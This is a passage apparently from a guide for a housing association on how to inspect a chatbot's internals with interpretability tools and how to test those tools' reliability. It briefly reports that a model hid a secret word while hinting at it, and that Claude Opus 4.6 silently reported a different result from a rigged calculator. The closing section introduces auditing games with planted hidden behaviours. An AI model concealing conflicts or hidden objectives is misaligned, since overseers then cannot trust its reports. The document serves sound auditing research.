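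The researchers average the table over many prompts because a table from a single prompt would mix a state's usual effect with effects specific to that text. They include later positions because a model may represent a concept several words before it outputs it, if it outputs it at all. An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a conversion for each layer but trains it to match the model's final output. The researchers found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate step on problems where that step is unspoken.

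In one example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens ranks it near the top at intermediate layers.

This shows that the model represents the spider. To test whether it uses that representation to reach the answer, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the two directions had length 1 and were at right angles, an activation measuring 4 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would measure 0.5 and 4 after the swap. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the intermediate concept for another produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller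 Claude Haiku 4.5.

Two further experiments suggest limits on what the association could conclude from a list of words. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the researchers asked it to do. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish despite the swap. In the other experiment, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them in about the right place. This requires some record of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

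The chatbot's reply might not depend on "Polish" even if the word appeared in the lens while the model read a tenant's message. The model might also use that information without the word appearing, in a form that the lens misses. The lens could miss a lot, because when the researchers tried to rebuild activations from small numbers of word directions, typically up to 25, these never accounted for more than 10% of the variation. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes "settled status", and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

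Anyone can try the method in a browser. Within a week of the paper's publication, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that Neuronpedia supported 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen families. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the states that can be made by combining a few word directions. When Lin and Chanin put the spider question to a Qwen model, "spiders" came top of its list. They also offer ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In October 2026 Neuronpedia announced an improved version, the J++ Lens.

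Another site, *Jacobian Lens Playground*, lets visitors chat with Qwen3.6-27B and look at the words behind its latest reply. Visitors can view the Jacobian lens, the logit lens or the difference between them, and can swap one word for another before the model replies again. The site leaves out any lens fitted to a base model whose only chat version has different weights, because the lens would not be valid for that version. For the same reason, a chatbot that a supplier has fine-tuned should have its own lens. Fitting one requires code and a GPU, and the site's instructions suggest about 100 prompts for a first attempt.

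### Activation patching

The spider experiment replaced one word's direction with another's. Activation patching instead takes a whole activation from a real run of the model, so the experimenter needs no list of words or features. It involves two prompts and three runs:

1. The model runs on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and answers "Paris". The software stores the activations.
2. The model runs on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and answers "Rome".
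3. The model runs on the target prompt again, but at one layer and one position the software puts in the activation from the first run. If the answer moves to "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change it.

In the first section's example, Lincroft and colleagues copied the state at "Tower" after layer 20. The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for that state, but a ranking like this can't show whether any later layer uses the state. The patch can show whether a later layer does, because the second and third runs differ only in that activation.

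Patching changes the computation and measures the effect, so it gives evidence about whether the model uses a piece of information, not only whether it represents it. If the answer stays at "Rome", though, the model may hold the information in several places, so that replacing one copy makes no difference. Researchers therefore repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, and plot how the answer changes.

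The association could use "I moved here from Poland in March and my boiler has broken" as the source and the same message with "Leeds" instead of "Poland" as the target. Staff would copy the state at "boiler" from the first run to the second. They could end both prompts with a question such as "Is this repair urgent? Answer yes or no" and compare the probability of "yes", because the chatbot's usual paragraph-long reply can change in many ways that don't matter. If the copied state lowered that probability, the state at "boiler" would contain something about Poland that affected the model's answer about urgency. This result would apply only to the yes-or-no question, so staff would still need paired messages to find out about ordinary replies.

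Patching normally takes programming. PatchLens, a website that Lincroft and colleagues designed for beginners, displays the logit lens for two prompts as grids and lets the user patch by dragging a cell from one grid to the other.

### Circuit tracing

Patching tests one suspected location at a time, whereas circuit tracing starts from an output token and looks for all the features that contributed to it and the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph.

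They first need a version of the model made of parts that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder won't do, because it splits up a single state and leaves out how the model gets from one state to the next. The team instead used a transcoder, which takes the input of a feed-forward network and predicts its output with a few features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

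$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In these formulas, $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ gives the activity of each feature at that layer, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward network. Training penalises prediction errors and the use of many features, much as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

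Replacing all the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts on which the original's prediction was very confident.

To study one prompt, the team makes the copy exact by adding the transcoder's errors on that prompt as fixed corrections. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these corrections are specific to a single input. The copy therefore matches the original only on that input, and each tenant's message needs its own graph.

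With the attention frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the graph can show every term. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible output tokens. The connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. Suppose one feature with an activation of 2 has a weight of 1.5 to the target, another with an activation of 1 has a weight of 2, and a correction adds 0.5. The target receives 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5. If its threshold is 4, it is active at 5.5, and the graph attributes 3 of that to the first feature.

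Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The software removes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. What remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A person then reads the features' labels and example texts, groups similar features and names the groups. Because this is slow, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

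Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the result with an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for outputting that word's first letter in the right place, and all three meet at a feature for outputting "DAG".

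"National" has almost no influence in this graph. The team suspects that the word mainly affected the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The graph shows what information moves from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since described a way to explain attention patterns with features and add the results to the graphs. The OpenMOSS team's solution is to replace the attention parts with interpretable features too. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

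An attribution graph describes the adjusted copy of the model, which can produce the same answer as the original in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and comparing the effects with those predicted from the graph. The effects generally matched the predictions, with some deviations. An unchecked graph is best treated as a detailed guess about how the model arrived at one token.

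Each graph covers only one token, but a chatbot's reply to a tenant may have a hundred or more. Staff could run the Poland and Leeds messages, find the first word where the replies differ and make a graph for that word. If the graph showed a path from "Poland" through a residence-status feature to that word, they would have a specific feature to suppress in the real model.

They could make a first graph without installing anything. According to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), a Neuronpedia user types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. At launch, the service covered only Gemma 2 2B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as the association's model. The underlying code, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), supports the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters. Tracing a model of that size requires programming,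 and the part of the software that handles Gemma 3 is experimental and slower than the default.

### Translators

Reading a graph or a grid of tokens takes a lot of work, so several groups have tried training a language model to read and describe these outputs in ordinary sentences.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this with a modified copy of the model under study. The user runs the original model on a text, picks one or more activations and writes a question about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The software puts placeholder tokens in front of the question and, after the copy's second layer, adds an activation to the state at each placeholder:

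$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction scales the activation $v_i$ to a length of 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ gives it the same length as the state it is added to. For example, if the state is (0, 10) and the activation is (3, 4), the software adds (6, 8) and gets (6, 18). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and this step puts them on the same scale. The copy then answers the question in words.

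It learns to do this from about a million examples of three kinds, each with a known answer:

- In some, the original model had instructions to adopt a persona or obey a restriction, and the question concerns those instructions, for example "What is the assistant's tone?"
- Others turn seven existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
- In the rest, the copy gets the activations from a stretch of up to 20 tokens and has to predict the tokens just before or after it. Any text will do for this, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

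Training an oracle took 10 hours of computing on one high-end GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer type of GPU for a model with 70 billion. The oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models without further training. An association whose supplier has adapted an open-weight model could therefore use an oracle trained on the published version to inspect the supplier's version.

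One demonstration used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word from activations alone in 21% of tests, which is low but well above the 4% that the best earlier interpretability method achieved.

An oracle is a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer to almost any question. If staff gave it the activations at "boiler" and asked for the tenant's nationality, the answer "Polish" would be informative only if the oracle answered the same question differently for the Leeds message. Even then, the answer would show only that the model being inspected represents the tenant's nationality.

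Oracles have another limitation. Researchers can train them only on questions whose answers they already know, and have to hope that the skill carries over to other questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by training two models together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two:

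$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h_\ell)$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and $z$ is the description that passes between them. If the activation were (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produced (0.5, 0.8), the squared error would be 0.01.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the team begins with ordinary training on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more accurately. The team trains the reconstructor on the verbalizer's descriptions at the same time.

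The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average activation. If activations differed from their average by a squared distance of 0.05 and the typical error was 0.01, the result would be 0.8. The summaries alone get the pair to about 0.3 or 0.4, and the finished versions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

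This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The summaries and a penalty for straying too far from the starting point keep the descriptions readable, but they often contain made-up details about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for general themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

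Researchers can also use the descriptions to change what a model writes. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", the description of its state mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The team edited the description to say "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's state. In about half the attempts, the model's second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings.

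One of their cases resembles the board's question about nationality. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the writer for a non-native speaker of English, and they mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began. In one example, the message included the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the word was changed to "champagne". The team suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

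Ordinary testing had revealed that the model was switching languages, and the descriptions suggested where to look for the cause. Confirming the cause required access to the training data, which the association would not have for a model it downloaded. In another case, a rigged calculator gave Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong result of 492 for a sum, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. A second tool, an attribution graph, supported this by tracing the reply to features for numbers ending in 91.

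Neuronpedia hosts some of these autoencoders, so users can read descriptions in a browser. One is for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts but could not reproduce the poetry result with it.

### The software underneath

All these methods require software that can stop a model partway through a run to read or change its activations. TransformerLens and NNsight are two Python libraries that do this. Users of either need to know how developers build language models in PyTorch, the standard toolkit, as Lincroft and colleagues explain.

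Large models also need expensive hardware. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs open-weight models on shared servers. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight on an ordinary computer and sends it to the servers, which run the model with the requested changes and return the results. PatchLens runs the experiments behind its grid in the same way. The prompts leave the user's computer, so staff should use invented messages here too.

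Neuronpedia released its software, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. Lin (2026) writes in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it runs all the site's main tools, including the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders, circuit tracing and steering. Programs can use it to read or change a model's state at 34 standard points, which have the same names for every model. In Lin's test of the Jacobian lens on DeepSeek V4 Flash, interp-engine finished about seven times faster than Transformers, a widely used library, and produced the same outputs. These are the developer's own figures, but the scripts for repeating the checks are public. A companion tool calculates which GPU a given model and experiment would need.

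| Method | In a browser | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | PatchLens, *Jacobian Lens Playground* | TransformerLens, NNsight |
| Jacobian lens | Neuronpedia, *Jacobian Lens Playground* | Ready-made lenses for 36 models, or a new lens for any other open-weight model |
| Activation patching | PatchLens | TransformerLens, NNsight |
| Circuit tracing | Neuronpedia, for small models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B | *circuit-tracer*, for models including Gemma 3 27B |
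| Activation oracles | | Published code and trained oracles |
| Natural language autoencoders | Neuronpedia, for selected models | Published code and trained autoencoders |

Running these experiments now takes less code. InterpKit, a volunteer project, reduces common experiments to one-line commands and since July 2026 has had a visual interface that runs on the user's own computer. Lin expects many people to use interp-engine through AI coding assistants and suggests adding its name to the request. An association could get a working experiment that way without hiring a programmer. Its staff would still have to choose the pair of messages, the position to patch and a comparison that would show whether an apparent effect was an accident. A script can run without errors even when all of those choices are poor.

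## Technical tests of whether the readings are correct

If the housing association's staff find that a feature labelled "visa and residence status" is active on a message about a boiler, they can rely on that reading only if it passes several tests. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the model's activation well, or the feature describes a distorted copy of it. The label has to predict which texts activate the feature, and removing or strengthening the feature has to change the model's replies as the label suggests. A second autoencoder, trained on the same model from a different random start, should also contain much the same feature. If it doesn't, the feature may be an accident of one training run.

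Researchers test all of these, and a feature can pass one test and fail another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has become the standard set of tests. It has eight measures, which the researchers applied to more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. Most of their conclusions come from Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller and older model than the association's.

### Rebuilding the activation

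SAEBench measures reconstruction with a score called loss recovered, which is one minus the figure that Goodfire uses. With the losses in the earlier example (2.0 normally, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 5.0 with zeros), the score is 0.9. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good score necessary but not sufficient. In theory, an unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every activation, so it would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

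The true features of real language models are unknown, so their activations can't show whether an autoencoder with good reconstruction has also found the correct features. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They then trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

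When some features occurred far more often than others, as they do in real models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. The Gemma 3 dictionaries combine two of the three weaker designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka training.

The artificial features occurred independently of one another, which real ones don't. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a more elaborate artificial model with 16,384 features, many of them arranged in families. The average similarity between the learned directions and their closest true matches was between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. This result is more encouraging, but it measures average closeness, not the share of features found. A dictionary that rebuilds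 activations well may still lack a rare concept such as settled status.

### Predicting when a feature is active

Korznikov and colleagues scored labels in much the same way as Goodfire. GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a description of the feature. A second copy used that description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. Labels for ordinary trained autoencoders averaged 0.90.

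A score like this can overstate a label's accuracy because the inactive passages are chosen at random, and few of them come close to the concept. Suppose a feature responds only to Poland but is labelled "European countries". If two of the 50 inactive passages mention another European country, the label still scores 98%. If all 50 did, it would score 50%.

The other problem is that half the passages in the test activate the feature, whereas most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label is correct for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. Out of 100,000 passages, the label would fit 90 of the 100 active ones, but also 9,990 inactive ones. When staff see a text that fits the label, there is a less than 1% chance that the feature is active on it.

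Korznikov and colleagues also asked how well an autoencoder would score if it had learned much less. They trained versions on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. The closest match to normal training came from autoencoders whose feature directions could move only a limited distance from a random start:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
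| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the baseline was less random than "partly random" suggests. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. A direction of length 1 can do that and still have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to the start, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Versions with completely fixed directions did clearly worse on some tests, explaining 0.58 of the variation and scoring about 0.6 on changing facts.

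Even so, at one level of sparsity, the completely fixed directions and normal training both scored 0.70 at detecting known concepts with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, for almost any concept, a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that track it by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A good label score on a feature page is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses the concept.

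Heap and colleagues tried a harsher version of this test in 2025, using language models whose weights were still random. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that automatic labelling can find apparently meaningful features even in these models. Such a model has learned nothing about visas or nationality, but different words still produce different activations in it, and an autoencoder can pick up patterns in the text from those activations.

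### Feature absorption

A label can also fit every passage on a feature's page even though the feature fails to activate on other passages that match the label. This usually happens because a narrower feature activates in its place, a problem called absorption. The penalty for using many features encourages it.

Suppose the direction for "European country" is (1, 0) and the direction for "Poland" is (0, 1). A text about Poland contains both concepts, so its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two features needs both at a strength of 1 to rebuild the activation, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Training can instead rotate the Poland feature to (0.71, 0.71), which combines both concepts. That feature alone, at a strength of 1.41, rebuilds the activation equally well for a penalty of 0.14. This lowers the loss, but the "European country" feature is now zero whenever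 the text is about Poland.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on the rest, because other features have absorbed them. A feature's page lists only texts on which the feature is active, so reading it can't reveal such gaps. To find them, someone has to think of cases the feature might miss and test them.

In most designs, larger dictionaries had more absorption, but in Matryoshka autoencoders it rose only slightly as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The Gemma 3 dictionaries use Matryoshka training, so absorption is a smaller risk for the association than for users of many older dictionaries. The association should still check several nationalities before concluding that a feature covers them all.

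### Comparisons with simpler methods

The RAVEL test checks whether changing a model's features can alter one fact in its answers without altering related ones. For example, the change should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged. Trained autoencoders scored about 0.7 in the tests above.

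AxBench, published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, compared steering through sparse autoencoders with two simpler methods, and according to Chanin, both did better than the autoencoders. One was prompting, in which the user tells the model what to do. The other, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. For example, if the average were (2, 1) with the concept and (0, 1) without it, the steering direction would be (2, 0).

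Autoencoders have also performed worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read an autoencoder's features with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the original activations. Chanin reports that the autoencoder probes did worse when examples were scarce, when some examples were mislabelled, and when the test data differed from the training data. All three conditions are likely in a small organisation. Google DeepMind's negative results of March 2025, from a safety-related detection task, were consistent with both sets of findings. Simpler methods also do better on several tasks in SAEBench.

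So if staff already know they want to detect mentions of immigration, they should collect examples and train a probe, or pay somebody to do so. If they want to change the chatbot's tone, they should start with its instructions, although these don't always work. In the hiring study from the first section, instructions against bias failed in realistic conditions, but neutralising directions inside the models worked.

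The main defence of dictionaries is that these comparisons all start with a known concept. Logistic regression needs labelled examples, difference in means needs two sets of texts, and prompting requires naming the behaviour. An autoencoder needs none of these, so it can suggest a concept nobody thought to look for, as with residence status in the boiler message. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with known answers cover only a small part of what a model represents, and that scores may miss the insights people get from examining features by hand.

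This is a fair defence, and it fits how the association would use a dictionary. The artificial-data results weaken it somewhat, because the autoencoders found mostly common features, and a concept that nobody has thought of may well be rare. Still, a method that misses many concepts can usefully suggest a few, if staff test each suggestion in another way and don't treat the absence of a feature as reassurance.

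Individual features are also more informative than the raw activation values they come from. Karvonen and colleagues detected concepts from single activation values in Gemma 2 2B with an accuracy of 0.65, and features from every autoencoder they tested were significantly more accurate.

### Training the autoencoder again

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose tested whether autoencoders trained on the same data, but from different random starting weights, learn the same features. According to Chanin, only about 30% of the features reappeared. If the features were simply present in the model, the autoencoders should have learned nearly the same dictionary.

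The other 70% may still be meaningful, because two runs can divide the same information differently. One dictionary might have separate features for visas and residence, while a dictionary from a second run combines those two and separates asylum from work permits. But a finding that depends on one division may disappear in another dictionary, and you can learn very little about the model from the number of immigration features in a dictionary.

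Lan and colleagues recommend checking whether a feature reappears across several training runs. Users of published dictionaries can do a weaker version of this check with Gemma Scope 2, which has dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer. If the residence-status feature in the dictionary of 262,000 features closely resembles one in the dictionary of 16,000, it is less likely to be an accident. The lack of a match doesn't show that the feature is an accident, since the smaller dictionary may be too small to include something so specific.

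### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin, one of the developers of SAEBench, audited six of its measures in May 2026. He ran each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices made during testing. The label score averaged 0.839 and varied little, so a difference of 0.016 between two autoencoders would be enough to take seriously. Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, averaged 0.094 at one common setting, and a difference would have to reach 0.083, nearly the size of the score itself, to be taken seriously.

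He then tracked autoencoders' scores during training. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both fell at some settings, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender. It removes the features linked to gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. The association would want to do something similar with nationality, so it matters that the measure doesn't work well.

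With artificial data, Chanin could also test a perfect autoencoder, built from the data's true features. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on spurious correlation removal. Chanin advises against using either measure.

A version of the concept-detection test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 performed best, but even it did not separate similar autoencoders well. In a comparison of four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starts, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant ranked first for each of the three starts.

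The audit leaves less evidence for newer designs than there appeared to be in 2025, though they are probably still an improvement. In SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, but Chanin rejects two of those five. Their advantages on absorption, RAVEL and concept detection remain. He did not audit the absorption measure, and label scores can't be checked on artificial data because they need real text.

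### Testing lenses and translators

Independent tests of the newer tools are still few and mostly informal. In one 2026 test, the Jacobian lens did worse on GPT-2 than the older logit lens. The person who ran the test was not an AI researcher and used AI to write all the code, so it gives some idea of what an association's staff might manage.

The test used 60 prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the word the model would produce next. In the smallest GPT-2, the logit lens typically ranked it between 1st and 43rd. The Jacobian lens ranked it in the thousands at early layers and did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. It also did worse at predicting words up to five places ahead. Fitting it on 150 prompts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved its average ranking at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400,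 still far worse than the logit lens's. In the next larger GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other, where it ranked the word 221st and the logit lens ranked it 220th.

The GPT-2 result should be read cautiously, because the logit lens works unusually well on that model and ranking the next word is the task that suits that lens best. Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens to reveal intermediate steps, such as the unspoken "spider". Another group fitted the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.6 27B with only 25 prompts and reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments. Still, the GPT-2 result suggests that the Jacobian lens doesn't suit every model, so staff should try it on a question with a known intermediate step before relying on it.

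The GPT-2 exercise also nearly produced a false success. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the lens's table, the lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came top in its output, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well without using the prompt.

A researcher Anthropic invited to review the method expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. He considers it clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them. He also expects its errors to matter more when someone uses it to change a model's activations, because removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind.

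Translators are harder to check, because readers can't tell from a fluent sentence which parts came from the activation. Natural language autoencoders often add made-up details, and their main score measures only reconstruction. Using artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues showed that a sparse autoencoder can score well on reconstruction while missing most of the true features. This result may not apply to written descriptions, but a good reconstruction score alone can't rule out the same problem.

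A useful check on an activation oracle is to ask it the same question about activations from an unrelated text. If it also calls the tenant "Polish" when given activations from a recipe, its answer about the boiler message can't be trusted. Lan and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method this way, by running it where there is nothing to find and confirming that the result gets worse.

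### Errors in the software

All these tests depend on the software reading the right numbers from the model. Before releasing interp-engine, Neuronpedia compared the software's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability tools and of the Transformers library. Lin reports that the comparison revealed "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines", which his team helped to fix. He doesn't name the tools or say how large the errors were, so users can't tell which earlier results they affected.

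The association would find an error like this very hard to notice. A program that reads the wrong layer still returns a list of 5,376 numbers, and an autoencoder or a lens will turn them into plausible words. Running the same message through two independent tools is a reasonable precaution. Some methods also have a built-in check. For example, replacing the Jacobian lens's table with one that leaves every state unchanged should make its output identical to the logit lens's. The GPT-2 tester tried this and found that the outputs were identical.

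### Proposals for common standards

Two research teams once published contradictory explanations of how a small neural network performed the same mathematical task. Both papers passed peer review. A third team later found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues use this case to argue that interpretability needs agreed ways of auditing its claims. They list common mistakes with a check for each:

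| Method | Common mistake | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Treating a correlation as a cause | Change the activation and see whether the output changes |
| Activation patching | Relying on one choice of prompts | Repeat with several kinds of prompt |
| Sparse autoencoders | Assuming that a feature covers every case of its concept | Measure how many relevant texts activate it |
| Steering | Assuming that the effect holds on unfamiliar inputs | Test on varied material |

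They also work through an invented audit of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The audited study's results replicate and its prompts are sound, but it measures only the probability of the word "urgent", which can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose the scores for "urgent", "non-urgent" and all other words are 1, 1 and 3. Softmax gives "urgent" a probability of 11%. If patching changes the scores to 1, 1.5 and 0, that probability rises to 33%, even though "non-urgent" is now more likely than "urgent". The difference between the two words' scores reveals the problem, because it falls from 0 to −0.5. The auditors in the example therefore reject the study's conclusion.

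Lan and colleagues cite GRADE, a system doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence, as a precedent, but they don't yet propose grades of their own. They want a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, debate guidelines and trace each claim to the evidence behind it, perhaps with estimated scores for how well supported each claim is. They accept that a checklist can create false confidence, and say that nobody should rely on such a system until it has been tested in practice.

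The need for such checks seems real. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. Of these, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem, and 23.5% either hadn't checked whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. The sample is small, and most respondents used older methods. There is no recognised certificate yet, so an association that buys an interpretability report would have to ask which of these checks the supplier ran.

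### Ten minutes on a feature page

Staff can run simplified versions of several of these tests in a browser. For the residence-status feature, they could do the following:

1. **Read the passages before the label (two minutes).** Write down what the passages have in common, then compare that with the label. If the two disagree, trust neither until the next step.
2. **Test ten sentences (four minutes).** Five should fit the label in different words, such as "Her visa runs out in June" and "My settled status came through". Five should be near misses, such as "My parking permit runs out in June", "I paid with my Visa card" and "We went on holiday to Poland". Predict each result before looking. Someone tossing a coin would get nine or more right about 1% of the time, so a score that high means the label has some value. The mistakes are informative too. If the parking permit activates the feature,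 it may be tracking expiry dates.
3. **Look for gaps (two minutes).** Enter "She has a visa from" followed by several different countries. If the feature is inactive for one of them, search with that sentence to see whether a narrower feature has absorbed the case.
4. **Steer, and compare with an unrelated feature (two minutes).** Remove the feature and note how the reply to the boiler message changes. Then do the same with a feature for something like cookery that is also active on the message, if there is one, or add a small amount of it if there isn't. If the reply changes just as much, the first change may only show that the model is sensitive to being disturbed.

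Staff can drop a feature that fails the ten-sentence test, even if its label sounds relevant. If a feature passes, they can use it to write paired messages for the chatbot.

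## Experiments in which investigators look for a planted behaviour

These checks test only whether a feature's label is accurate. A feature can pass them all and still not help the housing association's board, because someone using the tool might not discover that the chatbot treats some tenants badly, or might discover it no sooner than by sending the chatbot messages.

Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which one group trains a secret behaviour into a model and investigators try to work out what it is. A game has a known right answer, which an audit of a real system usually lacks. Suppose the supplier trained a copy of the chatbot to give shorter answers to anyone who mentions a visa. Half of the association's staff could investigate it with chat and a feature browser, and the other half with chat alone. If both halves found the behaviour equally often, the browser would have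 added nothing, however good its labels were.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

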